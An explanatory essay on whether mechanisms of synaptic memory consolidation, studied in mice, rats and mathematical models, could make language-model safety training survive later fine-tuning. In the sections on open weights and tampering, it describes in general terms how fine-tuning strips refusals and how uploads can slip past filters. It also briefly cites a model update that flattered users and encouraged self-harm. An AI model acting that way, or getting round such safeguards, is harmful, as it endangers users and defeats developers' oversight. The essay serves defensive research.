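# Can synaptic consolidation show how to make AI safety training resist later fine-tuning?

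## Safety training, open weights and memory in synapses

Synaptic consolidation is the set of processes within a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, that make a temporary change in its strength last. These processes help explain how a brain can keep learning for decades and still retain old memories. Artificial neural networks lack this ability by default, and machine-learning researchers have designed training methods that imitate consolidation. Some have since tried such methods to keep language models from losing their safety training, because a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can stop refusing after a little further training.

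### Training a model and publishing its weights

A language model is an artificial neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences others. During training, the network produces an output, and a formula called the loss function scores how far that output is from the desired one. An algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and training then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many such steps, the network can perform the task, and its skill is spread across the weights.

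In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a collection that can contain trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. After pretraining alone, a model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Safety training comes afterwards. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for answers that human raters prefer, until it has a trained tendency to behave safely, called a safety disposition. Researchers usually measure this tendency by the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers. Many papers call this the "attack success rate". Here, a safeguard is anything built into a model to prevent harmful use. This includes safety dispositions and also missing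 knowledge, since a model that never learned a dangerous technique cannot explain it even if it does not refuse.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. A law firm, for example, might fine-tune a general model on contracts. Safety training is often a round of fine-tuning too, and it changes the same weights by the same procedure. Ordinary training does nothing to make the changes from safety training more permanent than later ones.

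Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and change. Casper and colleagues describe what a developer gives up by publishing. A company that serves its own model can filter harmful requests and answers, watch for misuse, and close accounts. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without filters or monitoring. The developer also can't take back a bad release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. It couldn't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

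These models are now very widely used. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open language models by March 2026, six times the total a year before. The count is a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and copy it internally. The growth is harder to explain this way. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion weights, so experiments on small models, which academic groups can most easily afford, are relevant to the models people use.

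Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that a congressional investigation had found American startups and Fortune 500 companies adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Anyone who can customise a model this freely can also remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee, which ran the investigation, put the cost of doing so for one recent and capable Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees argue for restrictions on such models, so they are an interested party. But Casper and colleagues, who also stress the benefits of open weights, write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data.

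### Who controls the later training

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) uses the general term "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or internal activity that can undermine its safeguards, including changes that nobody meant to be harmful. If enough training can always remove a safeguard, tamper resistance has to be a matter of degree, measured by how much effort the removal takes and how much it reduces the model's other abilities. Three situations recur in the research, and they differ in who chooses the data and who controls the training.

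In one case, a user fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose and accidentally weakens its safety, which can happen even when the data contain nothing harmful. This user wants what the defender wants, and would have good reason to adopt a training method that protects the safety disposition, provided that it requires little extra effort or expense and does not spoil the task they care about. But they may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Someone who has fine-tuned a model to sort invoices will check how well it sorts them, but may not check whether it is still safe. Hossain and colleagues observe that even safety evaluations often cover only the original model, not the adapted versions.

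In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the data, and the provider trains the model and serves it from its own machines. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement. In its setting, the provider carries out the safety training and decides how the fine-tuning runs, but doesn't control what the customer uploads. The upload may contain some harmful examples, included carelessly or deliberately. Screening the data helps only partly, because a customer can write harmful examples that pass the provider's filters. The provider can also add its own safety examples to the training, limit how far the weights move, or test the model before letting the customer use it.

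An adversary who has the weights is much harder to defend against. This person has downloaded an open-weight model, wants it to answer harmful requests, and controls the data, the training method and the number of attempts. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by when they act, and they point out that any defence applied during or after fine-tuning requires a provider who controls the process. Open-weight models therefore have only the defences the developer built in before release. Hossain and colleagues also sensibly count an attack as successful only if the tampered model answers more harmful prompts while keeping most of its general ability. Training can damage a model so badly that it agrees to every request but can't carry any of them out competently, which leaves it of little practical use.

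A result from one of these situations does not automatically apply to the others. A method that keeps a hosted model safe may consist entirely of steps the provider takes during fine-tuning, and an adversary will skip them.

### Memories in the strengths of synapses

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another across synapses. When a neuron fires, it makes the cells on the other side of its synapses more or less likely to fire, and the size of this effect is the strength of the synapse. Experience changes these strengths, and neuroscientists believe these changes are a large part of the physical basis of memory.

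*Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) explains how synapses store a memory using Pavlov's conditioning experiment. At first, a tone produces no response in the relevant circuit of an animal's brain. If food consistently follows the tone, synapses in the circuit change until the tone alone produces a signal that food is coming. A different tone still produces no signal. The full set of changes that encodes the memory is called its engram. An observer could not tell from one synapse that this tone means food, just as they could not tell from one weight in a language model that the model refuses to help with a poisoning.

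A simple mathematical model shows how many memories can share the same connections. The Hopfield network, which dates from 1982, consists of $n$ units that are each either active (+1) or inactive (−1), with a connection between every pair. A memory is a pattern of active and inactive units. To store $p$ patterns, the model sets the strength of the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to

$$W_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{(1)} x_j^{(1)} + x_i^{(2)} x_j^{(2)} + \dots + x_i^{(p)} x_j^{(p)}}{n}$$

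where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the state of unit $i$ in pattern number $k$. Each pattern in which the two units agree raises the strength of their connection, and each pattern in which they differ lowers it. Recall works by settling. Start the network in a damaged version of a stored pattern, let each unit in turn switch to whichever state its incoming connections favour, and the network usually repairs the damage and comes to rest in the original.

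Storing a pattern changes every connection, which limits how many patterns the network can hold. For random patterns the limit is about $0.138n$, where $n$ is the number of units, so a network of a thousand units can hold about 138. Beyond that limit, the network abruptly loses the ability to recall any pattern, not just the latest one. One remedy is to let each pattern's contribution fade with time. The network can then keep learning indefinitely, but it steadily forgets its oldest memories.

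A memory system with limited capacity faces the stability-plasticity dilemma. It must change its connections to record anything new, but every change disturbs what those connections already store. The more easily synapses change, the faster the system learns and the sooner it forgets. Yet people seem able to learn quickly and still retain old memories. They can remember a name after a single introduction and keep some memories for life. Zenke and Laborieux note that learning volleyball does not impair the ability to ride a bicycle, though the two skills use overlapping muscles and presumably some of the same circuits.

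Neuroscientists have proposed explanations at two levels for how the brain keeps old memories while learning new things. At the level of brain regions, a fast-learning area such as the hippocampus may take in new experiences and gradually pass them on to the slower neocortex, perhaps by replaying them. At the level of the single synapse, the state of the synapse's elaborate biochemical machinery can alter how easily its strength will change in future. This kind of alteration is called metaplasticity. Two synapses of equal strength may therefore differ greatly in how easily they change, and one that has become hard to change can preserve an old memory while its neighbours store new ones. Zenke and Laborieux describe the mechanisms behind the brain's success as still poorly understood, so an engineer who wants to copy them has hypotheses and models but no finished design. A weight in an ordinary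 artificial network is a single number with no inner state like the synapse's, and standard training doesn't record whether an earlier skill depends on it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of an earlier skill when a network trains on a new task. Zenke and other colleagues published a small example in 2017, which Zenke and Laborieux use to illustrate the problem. A network learned to tell images of handwritten 0s from 1s with nearly perfect accuracy. It was then trained to tell 2s from 3s, without seeing any more 0s or 1s. It learned the new task just as well, but its accuracy on the first task fell close to chance, which is 50%. The second round of training changed weights that the first skill relied on, because the loss function measured only errors on 2s and 3s.

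The network forgets even though it has room for both tasks. It can learn all ten digits if training mixes them together from the start, so some settings of the weights serve both tasks, but training on one task after the other fails to find them. The old skill and the new one therefore need not compete, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent forgetting. The collapse of an overloaded Hopfield network is sometimes also called catastrophic forgetting, but that failure does come from a full memory.

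Fine-tuning destroys safety training much as new learning overwrites old memories in a network. The proposal examined here is that mechanisms that protect memories, in synapses or in algorithms modelled on them, might also protect safety training.

Alssum and colleagues put the proposal in a form that researchers can test. They treat safety training as the first task and the customer's fine-tuning as the second. If $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ stands for the weights after safety training, $\theta^{*}$ for the weights after fine-tuning, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ for the loss on the safety examples, the aim is

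$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^{*}) \approx L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

while the model still learns what the customer wants. Ordinary fine-tuning takes no account of $L_{\text{safe}}$ and often lets it rise steeply. Research on continual learning, the study of how networks can learn one task after another, offers several ways to hold it down, among them elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers have paid less attention to how well such methods preserve safety than to how well they preserve ordinary skills.

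The analogy suits harmless fine-tuning better than harmful fine-tuning. Learning to tell 2 from 3 does not contradict anything the network knew about 0 and 1, and learning to sort invoices does not contradict a refusal to help build a weapon. In each case a network can in principle satisfy both lessons, and the only problem is that learning the second damages what it learned from the first. Harmful training data are different, as Alssum and colleagues recognise. Such data teach the model to answer the very requests that safety training taught it to refuse, so it cannot satisfy both lessons. A mechanism that protects old memories would then have to make the model resist learning what the new data teach, as well as prevent accidental damage.

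## Animal experiments on how memories are kept and erased

In experiments on animals, mostly mice and rats, some neuroscientists have studied accidental damage to memories by watching individual synapses while an animal learns one thing after another. Others have tried to destroy an established memory, usually to find out what maintains it.

### Spines that outlast later learning

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) explains that bigger spines tend to carry stronger synapses. A researcher with a good enough microscope can therefore track a living animal's connections by imaging the same stretch of dendrite again days or months later.

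Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, imaged dendritic spines in mice whose neurons made a yellow fluorescent protein, through a patch of skull thinned to about a fiftieth of a millimetre. The mice trained on the rotarod, a standard test of motor skill in which they must stay on a rod that turns faster and faster. Over two days, they grew about 5–7% more new spines, as a share of the total, in the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimbs. Mice that ran a similar distance on a slowly turning rod showed no such increase, so exercise alone did not explain it. Two more days of the same training brought no further burst of growth, but making the mice run backwards did.

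More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks. Those that stayed seem to matter for performance, since mice that still had more of their earliest new spines on day seven ran better that day (correlation r = 0.93). The total number of spines a mouse grew that week did not predict its performance.

Older spines were much more durable. Yang and colleagues kept some adult mice in ordinary cages and others in cages hung with strings of beads, which they rearranged daily so that the mice had to keep finding new ways to their food. After five months, about 86% of the existing spines in the brain area that handles whisker sensations had survived in the mice in ordinary cages, and about 83% in the mice in beaded cages. Mice that trained on the rotarod for a week at one month of age still had the skill at four months, although they had lost about 30% of the spines they had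 at the time of training.

The evidence that learning leaves lifelong marks is much weaker. Only 2 of 42 new spines in the motor cortex were still there after three months, and only 2 of 50 in the whisker area after five months. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to their counts and estimated that about 0.8% of newly formed spines have an average lifetime of 73 to 80 months, roughly twice as long as a mouse lives, but nobody observed a spine for that long. The study is also correlational, and it does not establish that the surviving spines held the skill or why they survived when their neighbours did not. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, published in 2026, still describes the factors that determine a spine's lifetime as only partly understood.

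Synapses don't last equally long in all parts of the brain. Ozcan (2017), in *Filopodia*, cites a study of adult mice in which the observed part of the hippocampus replaced nearly all its connections within a few weeks, while about 60% of those in the neocortex were stable. This fits the idea that the hippocampus learns quickly and passes memories to the neocortex. It also means that durable synapses are only part of how a brain remembers.

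### Separate branches for separate tasks

If two skills use the same neurons, learning the second could still spoil the first. Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca(2+) spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, found one way the brain may avoid this. They studied neurons in the motor cortex of mice learning different motor tasks. These neurons have many branches, and a branch can produce a calcium spike, a sudden rise in calcium that can cause lasting changes in the synapses there. Different tasks caused calcium spikes on different branches of the same neuron, and the spikes caused lasting strengthening of the spines that were active at that moment.

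Cichon and Gan then switched off a class of inhibitory neurons that normally help keep calcium spikes from different tasks on separate branches. With these neurons off, two tasks often caused spikes on the same branch. When spines that one task had strengthened were active a few seconds before a calcium spike caused by the other task, they weakened again. Accordingly, learning one task undid the animals' improvement on another.

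This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first task had made its synapses resistant to change, because they weakened readily once the second task used the same branch. They had been protected because the second task normally used a different one. An engineer could imitate this by giving each skill its own weights, but the protection would fail against anyone who could direct later training at the weights that hold the old skill.

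The finding is open to question. According to *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, Cichon and Gan imaged only short stretches of dendrite, which makes it hard to distinguish activity in one branch from activity throughout the cell. A 2023 review, *The dendritic engram*, notes that most calcium-imaging studies have found that activity in dendrites and cell bodies is highly correlated. If so, branches may be less independent than the experiment suggests.

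### Erasing a skill with light

To test whether spines store a memory, an experimenter has to alter the spines that changed during learning, leave the rest alone, and see whether the memory weakens, because watching spines come and go cannot prove that they store anything. Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues built a tool for this in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015). They gave mice the gene for an artificial protein that collects in spines that have recently appeared or grown. The protein glows, which shows where those spines are, and blue light activates a part of it that makes them shrink.

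The mice improved with training on the rotarod. In about one in six neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex, learning had remodelled about 15% of the spines. When the experimenters shone blue light on the motor cortex, the mice lost the new skill, and those that had learned the most lost the most. The result is convincing because, in a control experiment, shrinking the spines that had grown during a different motor task in the same part of the cortex did not harm the rotarod skill. Hoshiba and colleagues, from the same research group, report that more than half of the spines strengthened by the second task had not been strengthened by the rotarod task. When mice trained again on the rotarod after the erasure, they tended to strengthen the same spines as before.

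This is good evidence that specific synapses were necessary for a specific skill, but the memory was young. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory*, a review, reports that light disrupted the skill straight after training or a day later, but not two days later. By then, the skill may have depended on changes that the protein did not mark, or too little of the protein may have remained in the spines. The experiment cannot show whether light would erase a skill that a mouse had practised for months.

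The light may also not destroy everything it affects. The light-sensitive part of the tool is a version of Rac1, a protein that helps control the internal skeleton of a spine. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, another group activated Rac1 throughout the cells in the mouse hippocampus that had been active during learning. Recall fell sharply on day four but had partly or fully recovered by day seven. Rac1 does not always shrink spines, either. Saneyoshi, Suematsu and Hayashi (2025), in *Transient Photoactivation of Rac1 Induces Persistent Structural LTP Independent of CaMKII*, found that briefly activating it with light produced a lasting enlargement of spines in hippocampal neurons. The 2015 team checked that their own tool shrank the spines it labelled, so their erasure result still holds, but activating Rac1 does not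 always erase a memory permanently.

### How a temporary change becomes permanent

To study how synaptic changes become lasting, neuroscientists mainly use long-term potentiation, the strengthening of a synapse after a brief burst of high-frequency stimulation. Its early phase fades within about one to three hours and needs no new proteins. Its late phase can last for many hours or days, but does not develop if a drug stops the cell from making proteins.

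A neuron makes many of these proteins in its cell body, which serves thousands of synapses, yet only the synapses that took part in the learning become permanently stronger. To explain this, *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation* (Frey and Morris, 1997) proposed that a stimulated synapse acquires a temporary tag. The tag lets the synapse capture proteins that the cell has made for any reason, and these proteins, not the tag itself, make the change last.

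To test this, Frey and Morris stimulated two separate sets of synapses, A and B, on the same neurons in slices of rat hippocampus. Strong, repeated stimulation of A caused the cells to make proteins, and A stayed strong for hours. Weak stimulation of B normally produced an increase that faded in less than three hours, but when it followed the strong stimulation of A, the increase in B lasted as well. B had set a tag and captured proteins that the cells had made because of A. In another version, Frey and Morris blocked protein production after stimulating A, and only then stimulated B strongly. The increase in B still lasted, presumably because the proteins from A were already available. The tag disappeared in less than three hours.

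Something similar happens in whole animals. In *Induction of long-term memory by exposure to novelty requires protein synthesis*, Moncada and Viola (2007) gave rats a mild lesson that they would ordinarily have forgotten by the next day. The rats remembered it if they explored an unfamiliar place at around the same time, but not if the place was familiar. This may be part of why people remember trivial details of a dramatic day.

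Researchers have not agreed on what the tag is made of, and *Dendritic Spine Plasticity*, a 2020 review, describes the precise mechanism as still debated. The principle is still useful for designing learning algorithms. A synapse can hold a temporary record of its involvement in an event, separate from its strength, and a later signal can determine whether the change becomes permanent. But that signal is a crude guide to what is worth keeping, since the memory of a trivial event can become permanent if the event happens at the right time. A developer who wanted to consolidate a model's refusals would need a better signal.

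### Synapses that become harder to change

Huang, Colino and colleagues (1992), in *The influence of prior synaptic activity on the induction of long-term potentiation*, demonstrated metaplasticity, in which a synapse's past activity affects how easily its strength can change later. Working with slices of hippocampus, they gave one set of synapses weak bursts of stimulation, which produced no lasting change in strength. When they then applied stimulation that would normally cause long-term potentiation, those synapses resisted being strengthened, while others on the same cells that had not received the weak bursts responded as usual.

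This resistance wore off within an hour or two, and strong enough stimulation overcame it sooner. The resistance was also to strengthening, whereas protecting an old memory would require strong synapses to resist weakening. The experiment therefore shows that a synapse's strength and changeability are separate properties, as the mathematical models of protected synapses require, but not that brains use metaplasticity to preserve memories for years.

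Hoshiba and colleagues describe an older experiment that is more relevant to protection. The experimenters stimulated the hippocampus to potentiate its synapses just before animals began a spatial task. The animals then learned the task poorly, perhaps because the stimulation had used up the synapses that could still change. Well-established spatial memories survived this large, indiscriminate disturbance, but the experiment does not show whether they were protected by a change in the synapses themselves or by storage elsewhere in the brain.

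### Recall can make a memory fragile again

*Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval* (Nader, Schafe and LeDoux, 2000) challenged the view, held by many neuroscientists for much of the twentieth century, that consolidation happens once, leaving a new memory fragile for a few hours and then fixed. The experimenters played rats a tone and gave them an electric shock, so that the rats later froze in fear when they heard the tone. A day later, when the memory should have been fixed, they played the tone again without a shock. They immediately injected the amygdala, a region essential to fear learning, with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins. The next day the rats froze much less. The same thing happened when the experimenters waited two weeks before replaying the tone.

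The drug had no such effect on rats that had not heard the reminder or that were injected six hours after it. Recalling the memory had apparently made it changeable for a few hours, and the synapses needed new proteins to store it again. Neuroscientists call this second round of storage reconsolidation. It may be how a brain updates old memories with new information, but it also lets a treatment that is harmless to a stored memory damage one that the animal has just recalled.

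Not every recalled memory becomes changeable. Wang, de Oliveira Alvares and Nader (2009), in *Cellular and systems mechanisms of memory strength as a constraint on auditory fear reconsolidation*, found that memories formed by very intensive training in rats at first resisted disruption after recall, but became vulnerable after several weeks. Other studies have found that the age of the memory, the length of the reminder and whether the reminder contains anything unexpected also matter. Researchers call these limits boundary conditions. They are plausible, but they make the theory difficult to refute, because researchers can always explain a failed experiment by saying that the memory did not become changeable.

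Many attempts to reproduce these findings have failed. Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, ran seven experiments with standard procedures and several drugs, including anisomycin. None of the drugs reduced the rats' fear of the tone on a later test, although checks confirmed that the doses had their usual effects on the body or on behaviour. The team injected the drugs into the body instead of the amygdala, so the study did not exactly repeat the experiment from 2000, but it does count against the many studies that had reported success with injections into the body. A prominent 2010 study in people reported that a reminder followed by extinction (repeated exposure to the feared signal without the shock) prevented the fear from returning. Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation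 of fear memories in humans*, followed the procedure closely in a preregistered replication and found no lasting benefit.

Even when an experiment appears to erase a memory, the animal may still have it but be unable to recall it. In work from Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory, described by Hoshiba and colleagues, experimenters labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a place, then immediately injected anisomycin. The mice later behaved as if they had forgotten, but they froze when the experimenters used light to activate the labelled neurons directly. The drug had prevented the synapses from strengthening, and natural cues could no longer bring the memory back, but enough of it remained in the pattern of connected cells for an artificial cue to work. Researchers who test only behaviour can therefore mistake a hidden memory for a missing one. The same problem arises in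 testing whether a language model has lost a dangerous ability or only stopped showing it.

### The dispute over PKMζ

Cells replace the proteins in a synapse within days or weeks, but some memories last for decades. Something must keep passing the stored strength from old molecules to new ones. The best-known candidate is PKMζ (PKM zeta), an enzyme that stays active without the chemical signals that most related enzymes need. It appears in synapses during long-term potentiation and helps keep extra receptors in place, which keeps the synapse strong.

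Pastalkova, Serrano and colleagues (2006), in *Storage of spatial information by the maintenance mechanism of LTP*, trained rats to avoid one part of a rotating platform. They then injected the hippocampus with ZIP, a molecule designed to block the enzyme PKMζ. The rats forgot which part to avoid, even when they had learned it a month earlier and had received no reminder. The memory did not return when the drug wore off. Other laboratories soon erased other kinds of memory with ZIP. These results suggested that a long-term memory might depend on the continued activity of one enzyme.

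Two studies in 2013 cast serious doubt on this. *PKM-ζ is not required for hippocampal synaptic plasticity, learning and memory* (Volk, Bachman and colleagues) and *Prkcz null mice show normal learning and memory* (Lee, Kanter and colleagues) reported that mice bred without the enzyme learned and remembered normally. ZIP still had its effect in mice without PKMζ, so it must act on something besides PKMζ. The earlier experiments had therefore shown that ZIP could erase a memory, but not that PKMζ had been storing it.

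Defenders of PKMζ's role in memory replied that animals that have never had the enzyme may develop a substitute. *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory in mutant mice* (Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, 2016) supported this with a more selective tool, a strand of genetic material that stops cells from making new PKMζ. The strand impaired long-term memory in normal mice but had no effect in mutant mice without PKMζ, which appeared to rely on a closely related enzyme.

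Much the same group later investigated how PKMζ reaches the right synapses. The 2024 paper *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory* reports that a protein called KIBRA, which geneticists had already linked to differences in human memory, holds the enzyme at synapses that have been strongly active. Individual molecules of both proteins are replaced over time, but the synapse can stay strong as long as new ones keep joining those already there. Two drugs that stop the proteins from binding to each other reversed established potentiation and disrupted spatial memories in mice, including memories a month old. The drugs left ordinary transmission between neurons unchanged and, unlike ZIP, had no effect in mice without PKMζ.

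This is good evidence that normal mice use PKMζ and KIBRA to maintain at least some memories. Laboratories with no stake in the theory still need to confirm it, and the mutant mice show that a brain can maintain memories without PKMζ. If the account is right, such a memory lasts because the synapse keeps rebuilding it, and interrupting the rebuilding for long enough can erase it. A model weight stored in a computer file does not decay, so it needs no upkeep, but it also has no mechanism to restore its old value after someone changes it.

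### Extinction and the nets that protect fear

Extinction reduces a fear without any drug, and the animal gradually stops freezing at the tone. The fear comes back easily, even when the animal seems to have unlearned it. Bouton and King (1983), in *Contextual control of the extinction of conditioned fear*, extinguished rats' fear in a different chamber from the one where the rats had acquired it. The fear returned when they put the rats back in the original chamber. Rescorla and Heth (1975), in *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus*, found that a few shocks without any tone revived fear of the tone. Fear can also return with time alone. In Quirk's *Memory for extinction of conditioned fear is long-lasting and persists following spontaneous recovery* (2002), rats' fear had fully returned about ten days after extinction.

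For these reasons, most researchers think that extinction mainly adds a second memory, that the tone is now safe, which competes with the original. Quirk's rats lost their fear faster the second time, so they must have kept this second memory too. The safety memory is more fragile than the original and depends more on where and when the animal learned it.

Safety training may resemble extinction more than the original fear learning, since it teaches a model not to use some of what it learned in pretraining. If it adds only a little new learning and leaves the earlier abilities intact, a little further training could bring the old behaviour back, much as a few shocks revive a rat's fear. The analogy suggests that making safety training as durable as an animal's first memories may require changing when and how a model learns to be safe, as well as protecting the result, though it proves nothing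 about how models work.

The original fear is so durable partly because of perineuronal nets, lattices of protein and sugar molecules that wrap around certain neurons in the amygdala. In very young mice and rats, extinction does seem to erase a fear, which does not return. This changes at about three weeks of age, when the nets form. Gogolla, Caroni and colleagues (2009), in *Perineuronal nets protect fear memories from erasure*, dissolved the nets in adult mice with an enzyme called chondroitinase ABC. The mice then learned to fear a tone as readily as before, but extinction removed the fear permanently, as it does in young mice.

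Dissolving the nets let extinction erase a fear only if the mice learned the fear afterwards. When they had learned it before the treatment, extinction failed to erase it, as in untreated adults. The nets therefore seem to affect how an animal stores a memory, and removing them later does not make existing memories erasable. Of all these mechanisms, this is the most encouraging for someone who wants a safeguard that cannot simply be removed.

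The protection is not complete. In *Removal of perineuronal nets disrupts recall of a remote fear memory*, Thompson, Lensjø and colleagues (2018) dissolved the nets in part of the visual cortex of rats. The rats could no longer recall an old fear properly, but their recent memories were unaffected. How much the nets matter evidently depends on the brain region and the age of the memory.

The animal studies support consolidation as a defence against ordinary later learning. Mice keep most of their spines through months of new experience, and extinction stops adult animals from showing a fear but leaves the original memory intact. But experimenters have found some weakness in almost every established memory they have attacked with a precise enough tool, though some of these results have been hard to repeat. Those tools act directly on the machinery of storage, which everyday experience cannot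 do. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a harmless purpose is like everyday experience, whereas an adversary with the same weights is more like the experimenter.

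## Mathematical models of synapses that resist overwriting

Animal experiments can show that a memory survived, but they rarely show how long a given kind of synapse could protect it or how much that protection limits new learning. Theorists calculate both by giving model synapses simple rules and working out what happens to one memory as others are stored.

Much of this work goes back to a project, led by the physicist Daniel Amit around the start of the 1990s, to build an electronic chip that used transistors as a memory network. Fusi (2021) recalls in *Memory capacity of neural network models* that new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store practically nothing, which was a bigger problem than holding each artificial synapse in its state. Earlier models, such as the Hopfield network, had not revealed this problem because they let the strength of a connection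 grow without limit. The strength of a physical synapse is limited, and Fusi cites an estimate that a biological synapse has no more than 26 distinguishable strengths.

### How long a simple synapse keeps a memory

The standard calculation starts with $N$ synapses, each either weak or strong. Every new memory pushes each synapse toward weak or strong at random. The theorist tracks one memory, no different from the rest, while others arrive at a steady rate $r$.

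In *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005) judge whether a memory survives by what an "ideal observer" could detect if it read the strength of every synapse directly. No circuit in a brain can do that, so the calculated lifetimes are upper limits. The test is also easy, because the observer only has to recognise that an ordinary experience has happened before, and any surviving trace is enough for that.

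A memory counts as lost when its signal falls below the noise. The signal is how closely the synapses still match the pattern that the memory imposed on them. The noise is the typical size of the random fluctuations that all the other memories cause in that match.

Let $q$ be the chance that a synapse responds when an event pushes it. Storing the memory then leaves its mark on about $qN$ synapses. A synapse with only two strengths keeps no history, so the next event that takes effect there erases the mark, whichever way it pushes. Each later event spares the synapse with probability $1-q$. After a time $t$, about $rt$ events have arrived, and the share of marks still intact is roughly $(1-q)^{rt}$, or $e^{-qrt}$. The noise grows only as $\sqrt{N}$, because random pushes mostly cancel. (A million coin tosses typically stray from an even split by about 500, not by hundreds of thousands.) Leaving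 out constant factors,

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{qN e^{-qrt}}{\sqrt{N}} = q\sqrt{N}\,e^{-qrt}$$

and this ratio falls to 1 at

$$t_{\max} \approx \frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{qr}$$

With $r = 1$, time is measured in memories. If a million synapses always respond ($q = 1$), the lifetime is $\ln 1000$, or about 7 memories. A thousand times as many synapses would raise it only to about 10. Fusi and colleagues estimate from typical firing rates that a synapse might undergo a potential plasticity event every five seconds. At that rate, a million synapses would hold a memory for about half a minute.

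Even the figure of 7 is optimistic, because it depends on events reaching different synapses at random times, so that some synapses stay unchanged for a while by chance. If every memory reached every synapse at once, and every synapse responded, each new memory would completely erase the previous one.

Making the synapses less responsive lengthens a memory's lifetime but weakens its initial signal, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. With $q = 0.01$, the same million synapses keep a memory while about 230 others are stored, but its initial signal is only 10 times the noise, compared with 1,000 times before. The lifetime is longest at $q = e/\sqrt{N}$, about 0.0027 here. The memory then lasts while about 370 others are stored, but its initial signal is only 2.7 times the noise, regardless of the number of synapses. A weak initial signal matters because a memory barely above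 the noise can be recovered only from a nearly perfect cue.

If a synapse has to pass through $m$ intermediate strengths to get from one limit to the other, memories last up to $m^2$ times as long, but their lifetime still grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The gain also depends on accurately balancing the changes that strengthen the synapse against those that weaken it.

Elliott (2022) argues in *The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* that the signal-to-noise test is valid only for large numbers of synapses, and finds that it fails when each memory involves very few active neurons. An alternative is to measure when a neuron's response to the old memory first drops below the level at which the neuron fires. The comparisons below use the signal-to-noise test, which suits a million synapses but might be misleading for a few dozen.

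### The cascade model

Fusi and colleagues proposed a synapse that is easier to change at some times than at others. It is still either weak or strong, but it also occupies one of $n$ levels. The level affects how readily the synapse's strength can change, but not the strength itself. This is a simple form of the metaplasticity that experimenters have found in slices of hippocampus.

Suppose a strong synapse is at level $i$. An event that pushes it to weaken succeeds with probability

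$$q_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,i-1}}$$

which is certain at level 1, one half at level 2, one quarter at level 3, and so on down. (The deepest level follows a slightly different formula, for mathematical convenience.) A synapse that does weaken lands at level 1 of the weak state, where it is easy to change again. An event that pushes the strong synapse to strengthen cannot make it any stronger, but may move it one level deeper, with the same probability $1/2^{\,i-1}$. Weak synapses follow the mirror image of these rules.

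Therefore, at any moment, some synapses are at shallow levels and others are at deep ones. The shallow synapses respond to a new memory at once and give it a strong initial trace. The deep ones rarely change, so those that carry an old memory can keep it. A synapse's role is not permanent, because its level depends on its history.

This mixture of fast and slow synapses alters the shape of forgetting. In the simple model the signal falls exponentially, losing the same fraction in every interval. In the cascade it falls roughly as $t^{-3/4}$, losing about 40% each time the memory's age doubles, so an old memory fades much more slowly than a young one. Forgetting in people also tends to follow a curve of this kind, known as a power law. Fusi and colleagues fitted their results with

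$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{12\sqrt{N}}{5n\left(1+(rt)^{3/4}\right)}$$

and setting this to 1 gives a lifetime of

$$t_{\max} \approx \left(\frac{12}{5n}\right)^{4/3}\frac{N^{2/3}}{r}$$

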